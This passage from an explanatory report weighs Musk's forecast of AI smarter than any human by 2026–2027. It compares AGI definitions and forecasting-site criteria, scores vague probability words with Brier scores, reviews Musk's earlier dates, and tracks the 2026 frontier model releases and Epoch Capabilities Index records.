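| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
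| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for example, an AI must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English.

Musk's "any human" corresponds to Level 5. In the narrow column, Level 5 matches the some-tasks reading, which AI had already met by 2023. In the general column, Morris and colleagues call it artificial superintelligence. This is slightly weaker than the every-task reading, because a general system needs to reach the level on most tasks, not all of them. No cell in the table matches the overall reading. A system that was third-best in the world at every task would have a higher average than any person, but it would stay at Level 4.

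Morris and colleagues deliberately did not supply a benchmark. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they don't set a figure. Two judges could therefore disagree about whether a system has reached a given level if one requires 90% of tasks and the other 99%. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because it only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that generality comes in degrees. They propose five, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

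### Checklists of abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, takes a more concrete approach. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of research on how test scores correlate. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six that were physical or sensory. Each of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* is worth 10 points, and a total score of 100% means AGI.

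| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are out of date, and there appears to be no official score for any 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November 2026. The definition consists of tasks to try by hand rather than an automatic test, so anyone can score a model, but two scorers may disagree.

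A well-educated adult is a much lower bar than "any human", because very few of the hundreds of millions of well-educated people are the best in the world at anything. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics show that it had the arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus of an educated person, but not that it could compete with a leading mathematician. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly rules out the higher standard by excluding a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know and can do.

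The scale also stops at 100%, so it can't show whether an AI is better than people. Reaching 100% requires full marks in all ten abilities, which makes the test similar to the every-task reading, but with an educated adult in place of the world's best. A total below 100% wouldn't refute Musk's forecast on the overall reading either. An AI that couldn't store new long-term memories would score at most 90%, even if it made up for that with abilities far beyond any person's in the other nine areas.

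In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published the year's main new proposal. They list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each one, the tester finds what percentage of a large sample of people the AI outperforms. The scores aren't combined into a total, so strength in one faculty can't hide weakness in another.

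The highest profile the paper describes in detail is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, where the AI matches almost anyone in the sample. This is still well short of "any human". In a country with 50 million adults who finished secondary school, half a million are above the 99th percentile in any one faculty. If a different 1% of people beat the AI in each faculty, a tenth of the sample beats it in at least one.

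In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues suggest a somewhat stronger test, in which the AI must equal or beat the best person in the sample in every faculty. They add that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best score in a sample depends on one person, who may have had a lucky day, and a larger sample would probably contain someone better. This stronger test is close to the every-task reading, with ten faculties representing all tasks. It is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues were working with academics to fill large gaps they had found in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

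*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) also comes close to the every-task reading. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scores an AI in each family by its worst result under fixed resources. An AI that gets 99 on four reasoning tests and 20 on a fifth scores 20 for reasoning. To reach a given level, an AI must pass a threshold in every family. To test Musk's forecast, a judge would have to set each threshold at the best human score.

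### How forecasting sites word the question

Forecasting sites have to write criteria that strangers will accept, sometimes with money or reputation at stake. Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. Anthony, a Metaculus user, posted the easier one, on "weakly general" AI, in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its criteria. A single system must be able to do four things:

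- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person in conversation, of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

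*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) describes all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. In late October 2025, forecasters estimated that the first such system would be devised on 17 October 2027.

The harder question drops "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on a site where people bet with play money, copies its criteria:

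- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the AI
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, with a suitable robot body
- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer

The exam rule sets a minimum score as well as an average, so an AI can't pass by excelling at only half the subjects. A judge could apply the same kind of rule to Musk's phrase. Both questions also require a "unified" system, which rules out a combined set of specialist programs.

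The harder question is too strict in one way and too lenient in another to test the Davos forecast. An AI that out-thought everyone alive could fail it by being unable to assemble the model car, a robotics task, and Musk gave robots a separate timetable. But each criterion is something at least some people can do, and scoring 90% on exam questions is very different from beating the best expert in each subject. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it is too weak at 76%, though the outcome depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the AI that meets the criteria AGI.

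The harder question also has a loophole, because an AI company could settle it with an announcement that others found credible. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a vote by its author and two AI experts, or a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers, whichever comes first.

On 6 December 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. In late October 2025 it had been June 2033. In a third Metaculus question, closer to what Musk described, casens (2021) asked how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow weak AGI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). The estimate in October 2025 was 32.6 months. Added to the estimate for weakly general AI at that time, this gives mid-2030, although adding two medians is only a rough guide.

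The best-known forecasting sites (Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi) don't appear to have a question that uses Musk's Davos wording, so there is no market probability for it. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that scores public predictions, marked his earlier forecast, for the end of 2025, as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). A bet would have required Musk to agree on a criterion with whoever bet against him. Marcus, who has his own list of ten challenges for AI, writes that he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on predictions of this kind and got no reply.

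### Three sample criteria

The criteria below share some rules. The AI must be one system, released or not, whose results outsiders have checked. It can be a team of agents if no person helps it during the task. The developer may use any general-purpose setup but not one built for a particular task, and may spend at most $10,000 per task. The people the AI is compared with work without AI. Three judges with no financial interest in the outcome decide by majority on 31 December 2026, using whatever is public by then. A supporter of the forecast picks one judge, a sceptic picks another, and those two choose the third.

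| Reading | What the judges examine | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | For each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, the published comparison that includes the strongest people. The average adult is 0 and the best person tested is 100. The AI can score below 0 but not above 100. | The AI averages more than 75, both with equal weights and with its weakest faculty counted twice. |
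| Every-task | All published comparisons between AI and leading experts on intellectual tasks with a fixed scoring rule. | There are at least 100 such tasks, covering all ten faculties, and no person beats the AI on any of them. A tie at full marks counts for the AI. |
| Some-tasks | Results from 2026 on tasks that take people at least five years of training. | On at least three tasks, no two in the same specialty, one general-purpose AI beats recognised leaders or solves a problem that specialists had failed to solve for ten years. |

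The bar for the overall reading is 75 because nobody is the best at everything. Suppose that scores in each faculty follow a bell curve and that any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly what we would see if a general factor explained half of the variation. The spread of people's averages over ten faculties is then √((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10), or about 0.74, times the spread of their scores in one faculty. The best all-rounder is therefore about 74% of the way from the average person to the best specialist. Counting the weakest faculty twice limits how uneven the AI can be. An AI that scores 100 in nine faculties and 0 in the tenth still passes with 82, but one that scores 100 in eight and 0 in two fails, because the double counting lowers its average from 80 to 73.

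Real scores may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, and the best person tested is rarely the best person alive, which makes the test too easy. The cap at 100 makes it harder, because the AI gets no credit for scoring far above people. The judges would leave out any faculty without a usable comparison, and give no verdict if more than three were missing. Leaving faculties out probably favours the AI, since learning over weeks is both a likely weakness and one of the hardest things to test.

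The every-task criterion needs the tie rule because people can already do some tasks perfectly. Nobody can beat a perfect noughts and crosses player, so without the rule no AI could ever pass. Even with the rule, an AI can fail the whole test because of one obscure puzzle. The criterion also leaves out work that has no agreed scoring rule, such as writing a great novel, and a hundred tasks are only a sample of the intellectual work people do.

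The some-tasks criterion leaves out nearly everything else a mind does, so an AI could pass it and still be unable to learn an ordinary office job. Testing on unsolved problems also favors the AI. If it attempts thousands and solves a few, the judges compare it with people only on the few it solved.

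## How much certainty the forecast carried

Musk was far less sure of his first date than of his second. He said AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of 2026 but would exist "no later than" 2027. Neither phrase is a number, so anyone scoring the forecast must first estimate the probability each one conveyed.

### What people take "might" to mean

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent what odds he had meant, Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for CIA colleagues. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording, and their odds of an attack ranged from 20% to 80%.

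Kent tried to fix the problem with a table. In it, "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. He gave no number for "might", which he grouped with "possible", "could" and "may". He wanted analysts to keep these words for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they could not estimate. By this rule, Musk's first claim means only that the chance for 2026 was above zero and below 100%. Kent conceded that in everyday speech "possible" often means a low chance, below 40, 30 or 20%.

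In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the article that followed Kent's, Wark reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a percentage, in steps of ten, and the policy officers did the same for a shorter list. Wark defined consensus as at least 70% of answers falling within 10 points of the most common one. For "might", the most common answer in both groups was 50%, but only 66% of the analysts and 59% of the policy officers answered within 10 points of it. For "will", the most common answer was 100%, and 91% of each group answered within 10 points of it.

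A much larger and more recent set of answers comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. People typed in a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*). In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers of 5,174 people. The median for "might happen" was 40%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 15% to 60%. For "will happen" the median was 100%, and nine people in ten answered 91% or more. So the newspapers that changed Musk's "might" to "will" raised the apparent probability from about 40% to about 100%. The quiz-takers were volunteers, mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States, and highly educated, so they are a poor sample of the public, though they may be a reasonable sample of people who follow Davos.

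These surveys measure how listeners interpret a word, and speakers may mean something else. Juanchich et al. describe experiments in which listeners typically took "possible" to mean about a 50% chance. But when people had to complete a sentence about what was possible, they tended to choose the most extreme outcome in the range, which had only a 5–10% chance. If Musk used "might" in this way, the end of 2026 was the earliest date he could imagine, and he may have thought it quite unlikely.

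Giving a number avoids the problem, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that communicators commonly prefer words, and that readers often ignore a separate table of what the words mean. The study tested other formats on 924 people, including one with the numbers in brackets beside the words.

### Why a bare "might" can hardly fail

Kent gives the example of a race with ten horses that any of them could possibly win, "even the one with three legs". Someone who says the three-legged horse might win is not wrong if it comes last. Similarly, if AI smarter than any human does not exist on 31 December 2026, Musk can reply that he only said it might. To refute him, a critic would have to show that, when he spoke, such AI was already impossible by year-end, and nobody could have shown that in January.

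One outcome can't refute a single forecast of 40% either, but the forecast can be checked together with the forecaster's other numerical forecasts. If someone gives many events a 40% chance, about four in ten should happen, and a large departure from that is evidence of poor judgement. Critics can't check a collection of "mights" this way unless they first agree on what "might" means.

A forecast with a numerical probability can also be scored. For a single forecast, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. The table shows the scores for three readings of "might".

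| "Might" read as | Score if such AI exists by the end of 2026 | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 0.5 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

Musk's score depends on how "might happen" is interpreted as well as on the outcome. Most people in Kucharski's quiz took the phrase to mean a probability between 15% and 60%. If the AI does not arrive by the deadline, Musk scores 0.02 at the low end of that range and 0.36 at the high end, sixteen times as much.

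The table also shows how much a forecaster gains by not choosing a number. A supporter can say that "might" meant 0.7 if the AI arrives and 0.3 if it doesn't, for a score of 0.09 either way. The best score that someone naming a number in January could have guaranteed was 0.25, and only by saying 0.5. Kent thought that analysts used vague expressions, consciously or not, to avoid responsibility for a difficult estimate. Musk was speaking off the cuff in an interview, and nothing suggests that he chose "might" for this reason, but it gives him the same protection.

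### What the 2027 date adds

"No later than next year" is much easier to get wrong. A reasonable reading is a 0.95 probability that the AI will exist by the end of 2027. That is the median answer for "almost certain" in Thimons's table and is within Kent's range for the same phrase. The forecast scores 0.0025 if the AI exists by then and 0.9025, close to the worst possible score, if it doesn't.

The two dates together also imply a probability for 2027 alone. Let p be the chance that the AI arrives by the end of 2026. The chance that it arrives during 2027 is then 0.95 − p. If 2026 ends without it, we divide by the probability of that happening, which is 1 − p:

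P(arrives in 2027, given that it did not arrive in 2026) = (0.95 − p) / (1 − p)

- If "might" meant 0.3, the implied chance for 2027 is 0.65 / 0.7, or about 0.93.
- If it meant 0.5, the chance is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.90.
- If it meant 0.7, the chance is 0.25 / 0.3, or about 0.83.

The more likely "might" is taken to mean, the lower the implied chance, because the 5% chance of missing both dates stays the same while the chance of missing 2026 shrinks. But the implied chance is at least 83% on all three readings, so someone who fully accepted the Davos forecast and saw 2026 end without such AI should still expect it within twelve months. The forecast therefore rests mainly on the 2027 date and can't clearly fail before 2028.

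These figures depend on the 0.95 probability, and Musk put "I would say" before the date. If that lowers the probability to 0.90, the implied chances for 2027 drop noticeably, to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.67. Even the lowest of these is higher than the probability most people take "might" to mean.

If the AI had the same chance of arriving in 2026 as in 2027, given that it had not already arrived, that yearly chance would have to be about 78% to reach 95% by the end of 2027. Few people would use "might" for a 78% chance. So either Musk expected much faster progress in 2027 than in 2026, or he did not think of the two dates as parts of one estimate. The first explanation fits his belief that progress is exponential, but the second is more likely because his answer took about thirty seconds.

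### Musk's earlier dates

Musk had been giving dates for AI overtaking people for almost nine years before Davos, though not always for the same event. In June 2017 he replied to a *New Scientist* headline about experts' prediction that AI would be able to beat us at everything by 2060. Hunter-Hart quotes his reply in *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans*: "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo." He argued that the 2060 date assumed linear progress when progress was exponential. Because the headline was about everything, his forecast falls under the every-task reading, and nobody can score it until 2040.

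His later statements are closer to the Davos forecast. In them, he often gives one date for AI smarter than any one person and a later date for AI smarter than everyone together.

| When Musk said it | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans together |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | In less than five years ("vastly smarter than humans") | No date |
| March 2024 | Probably in 2025 | Probably by 2029 |
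| April 2024 | Probably around the end of 2025 | Within five years |
| September 2025 | By 2026 | By 2030 |
| January 2026 | Perhaps by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 | Probably by 2030 or 2031 |

The 2020 statement fits the first column only loosely. In the interview in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk*, he said we were heading towards a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans, but he didn't say whether he meant smarter than any individual or than humanity as a whole. He added that this did not mean everything would go to hell in five years, only that things would get "unstable or weird". Cuthbertson (2020), in *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, took the statement as a significant revision of earlier estimates.

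Musk didn't always give a date. At the first AI summit, in November 2023, he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would become smarter than the smartest human. But Inquirer's *Elon Musk* also quotes him as saying it was hard to say exactly when that would happen.

Four months later he was more definite. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, reproduces his post of 13 March 2024, which gave 2025 as the year AI would be smarter than any single human. He repeated the date on 8 April in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) quotes him as expecting AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". According to Morris, Musk had previously expected full AGI only in 2029.

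In the April interview, Musk also gave an outer date, which most later accounts leave out. InDaily Queensland's *AI will be ‘smarter than the smartest human’ within next two years* (2024) quotes him as saying that AGI, if it means AI smarter than the smartest human, was "probably next year, within two years". Like the Davos forecast, this one gave a likely date and a limit. The Irish Times reports that it also depended on there being enough electricity and hardware, and BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024) says that shortages of power and advanced chips were hampering development.

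By September 2025, with more than three months of the year left, Musk had moved the date. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) reports that he said on the *All-In* podcast that AI could be more intelligent than any individual by 2026.

Musk's timeline shrank between 2017 and 2024, although by then he was also talking about an easier milestone. Since 2024 his dates have moved later. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) describes a timeline that keeps shrinking, which fits only the earlier period. In the roughly 21 months between the Tangen interview and Davos, the likely date moved 12 months later. If "within two years" meant April 2026, the outer date moved almost 21 months later, about as fast as time passed. If it meant the end of 2026, as some reports of the interview suggest, the outer date also moved 12 months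 later.

Musk's date for AI smarter than all of humanity has also moved later, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to count them as misses.

### Did the end-2025 forecast fail?

If "smarter than any human" means better at every cognitive task, the end-2025 forecast clearly failed. GPT-5, one of the leading models of autumn 2025, scored zero in *A Definition of AGI* for storing long-term memories, which any healthy adult can do. *Boys Who Cried AI* uses this reading and marks the forecast as incorrect, because it requires AI that surpasses any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks".

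It almost certainly failed on the overall reading too. GPT-5's total of 57% on the same checklist suggests this, though the checklist gives no credit for abilities beyond an educated adult's. Musk also evidently did not think that AI smarter than any human existed yet, because three weeks after the deadline, at Davos, he said it might exist by the end of 2026.

On the some-tasks reading the forecast came true, but, like the Davos forecast, it was already true when he made it.

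Musk's condition about electricity and hardware would let him argue that AI would have been smarter than any human by the end of 2025 if developers had got all the power and chips they wanted. That claim would be difficult to disprove, but the same defence would excuse almost any late forecast. According to Morris, Musk also said in the same interview that the chip bottleneck was easing.

"Probably" is also a weaker word than "will". Respondents to Kucharski's quiz gave "probable" a median probability of 75%. At that probability, the end-2025 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, which is bad, but even a well-calibrated forecaster gets one in four 75% predictions wrong.

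### What the record is worth

The simplest argument for distrusting Musk's dates is that his earlier ones were wrong, and always too early. Morris notes that his forecasts are often premature, especially when they involve products he is trying to sell. Musk said for years that self-driving Teslas would arrive soon, he originally expected SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck arrived more than two years late. Fortune (2017), citing a scientist in the audience, reported that Musk expected fully autonomous driving within two years and a system ten times better than human drivers within three. He also had something to sell in April 2024, when he was trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI.

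Suppose someone thinks the events Musk calls probable happen either 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. A miss is three times as likely under the lower rate, so after one miss the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 25%. A second, independent miss lowers it to 10%. The chance that his next "probable" event happens has then fallen from 50% to 30%. That is a substantial loss of trust, but an event with a 30% chance is still well worth preparing for.

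Musk's missed AI forecasts should count as little more than one miss, however, because the state of AI in 2025 refuted all of them. His 2020 forecast expired in the middle of that year and his 2024 forecasts at the end of it. His missed deadlines for cars and rockets are separate events, but they show how well he predicts his own companies' engineering, whereas the Davos forecast would come true if any company in the world built the AI.

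Musk's defenders can answer that being early is a smaller mistake than being decades late. The *New Scientist* headline that he disputed in 2017 came from a survey of more than 350 AI researchers. Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* reports that they gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, which would be about 2062. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, surveyed 300 leading researchers around the same time. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he says that most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least 50 more years, and concludes that the problem needed no immediate attention.

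The middle of Musk's 2017 range is 2035. If AI that is better than people at everything arrives before about 2048, his estimate will have been closer than the survey's, which was 2062. Forecasts on Metaculus are now closer to his date than to the survey's. The estimate for the harder of the site's two questions on general AI is April 2030, although that question requires much less than beating people at everything.

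Comparing forecasts by Brier score, where lower is better, can give the opposite result from comparing how far each was from the right date. If the researchers' 50% over 45 years means the same chance every year, it implies about a 12% chance by the end of 2025 and 15% by the end of 2027. For the 2025 deadline, the researchers score about 0.01 and Musk 0.56. For 2027, the researchers will score 0.72 and Musk 0.0025 if the AI arrives; if it doesn't, they will score 0.02 and he will score 0.90. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked about a harder milestone and Musk made his 2024 and 2026 forecasts with years of extra evidence. But it shows why both sides can claim the better record, since each year without such AI favours those who predicted decades, until it arrives.

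This also means that someone who says "next year" every year will eventually be right without any skill, and will be close to the right date for several years before that. Musk does deserve credit for expecting rapid progress when most specialists did not. The best evidence of that is his 2017 reply, which gave a ten-year window starting more than a decade later. His forecasts of AI smarter than any human within a year or two have a much weaker record.

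A reader in January 2026 therefore had good reason to take the possibility seriously and to give it less than a 95% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Musk's forecasting record matters most for judging 2027, which is still to come. For 2026, the abilities of the models developers built are far better evidence than anything he said in 2020 or 2024.

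## The frontier models of 2026 and their overall scores

AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2025. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, was 155 when Musk spoke at Davos and 174 by mid-November. But neither this index nor the other well-known one, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, rates people, so a record score can't show that a model is smarter than any human.

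### The year's main releases

In January 2026, the leading models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all less than ten weeks old. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*, OpenAI designed GPT-5.2 to finish whole pieces of office work, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation, not just answer questions.

On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus 4.6 could handle much longer tasks than earlier models. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of software task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and GPT-5.2 at 6.6 hours, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. GPT-5.3 Codex, though newer than GPT-5.2, scored 6.5 hours.

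Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, in The Decoder, reports that the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. OpenAI then set records on Epoch AI's index with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra limits on what users can do because Mythos 5 can break into software thought to be secure. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web applications. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate was 2.5% in October 2025, and that Fable 5 reached 16.1% in the July update,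 compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

On 24 July came Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first for selected customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. It was also much better at navigating unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation's judgement that the model had in effect reached human level on ARC-AGI-3, one test of this skill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

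Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during testing the model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, designed three electronic devices that worked, and helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It was also better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never trained for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it no better for most purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most tasks, but better for difficult, complex or long work. He also reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

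GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the model for users' hardest projects. Much of the improvement was in cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra for less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 for 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). These scores put GPT-6 Astra 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI thinks some of them missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026) in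 *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its newest model, on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) places it between the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon.

Developers also had models that the public couldn't use. Anthropic began a strictly limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The company had considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated 8 May, as unreleased. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI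 withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Unreleased models often have no public overall score, so Epoch AI's index can lag behind the best AI in existence. Mythos Preview, for example, existed about two months before Fable 5 took the record on the index. A model that met the forecast by its 31 December deadline might therefore not appear on the index until after that date.

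### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An overall score is difficult to produce because no model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is, so that a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

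expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability increases.

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

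A computer program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model shares some benchmarks with each. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The table shows the record score at the time of Davos and each new record of 2026. The scores up to June come from a table by Epoch AI, and the next two come from the 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

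| Release date | Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

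The record rose by about 19 points in the eleven months from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5.2, a rate of about 21 points a year. Before that, it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Nearly all of the acceleration came in the second half of the year. The rate was about 15 points a year up to Fable 5 and about 27 from then until Fable 5.2.

On a benchmark where GPT-5.2 Pro would score 50%, the formula gives Fable 5.2, which is 19 points ahead, an expected score of 82% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and 98% if it has ARC-AGI's.

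These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5, for example, and scores change whenever it refits the index with new data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the later table, while Fable 5 rose from 161.0 to 162.5 between two fits. Such changes could alter the year's gain by a point or two, but probably not by the six points that separate it from the trend. Anthropic has its own version of the index, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI* that Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones.

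Equal gains on the index may not mean equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because in both the size of a point depends on assumptions in the statistical model. The record also rose by about 19 points in the fifteen months before GPT-5.2 Pro, but that doesn't mean AI became "smarter" by the same amount in both periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since developers can more easily train models on tasks with a clear right answer. Much of what people mean by good judgement involves tasks that are hard to check.

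### The Artificial Analysis index

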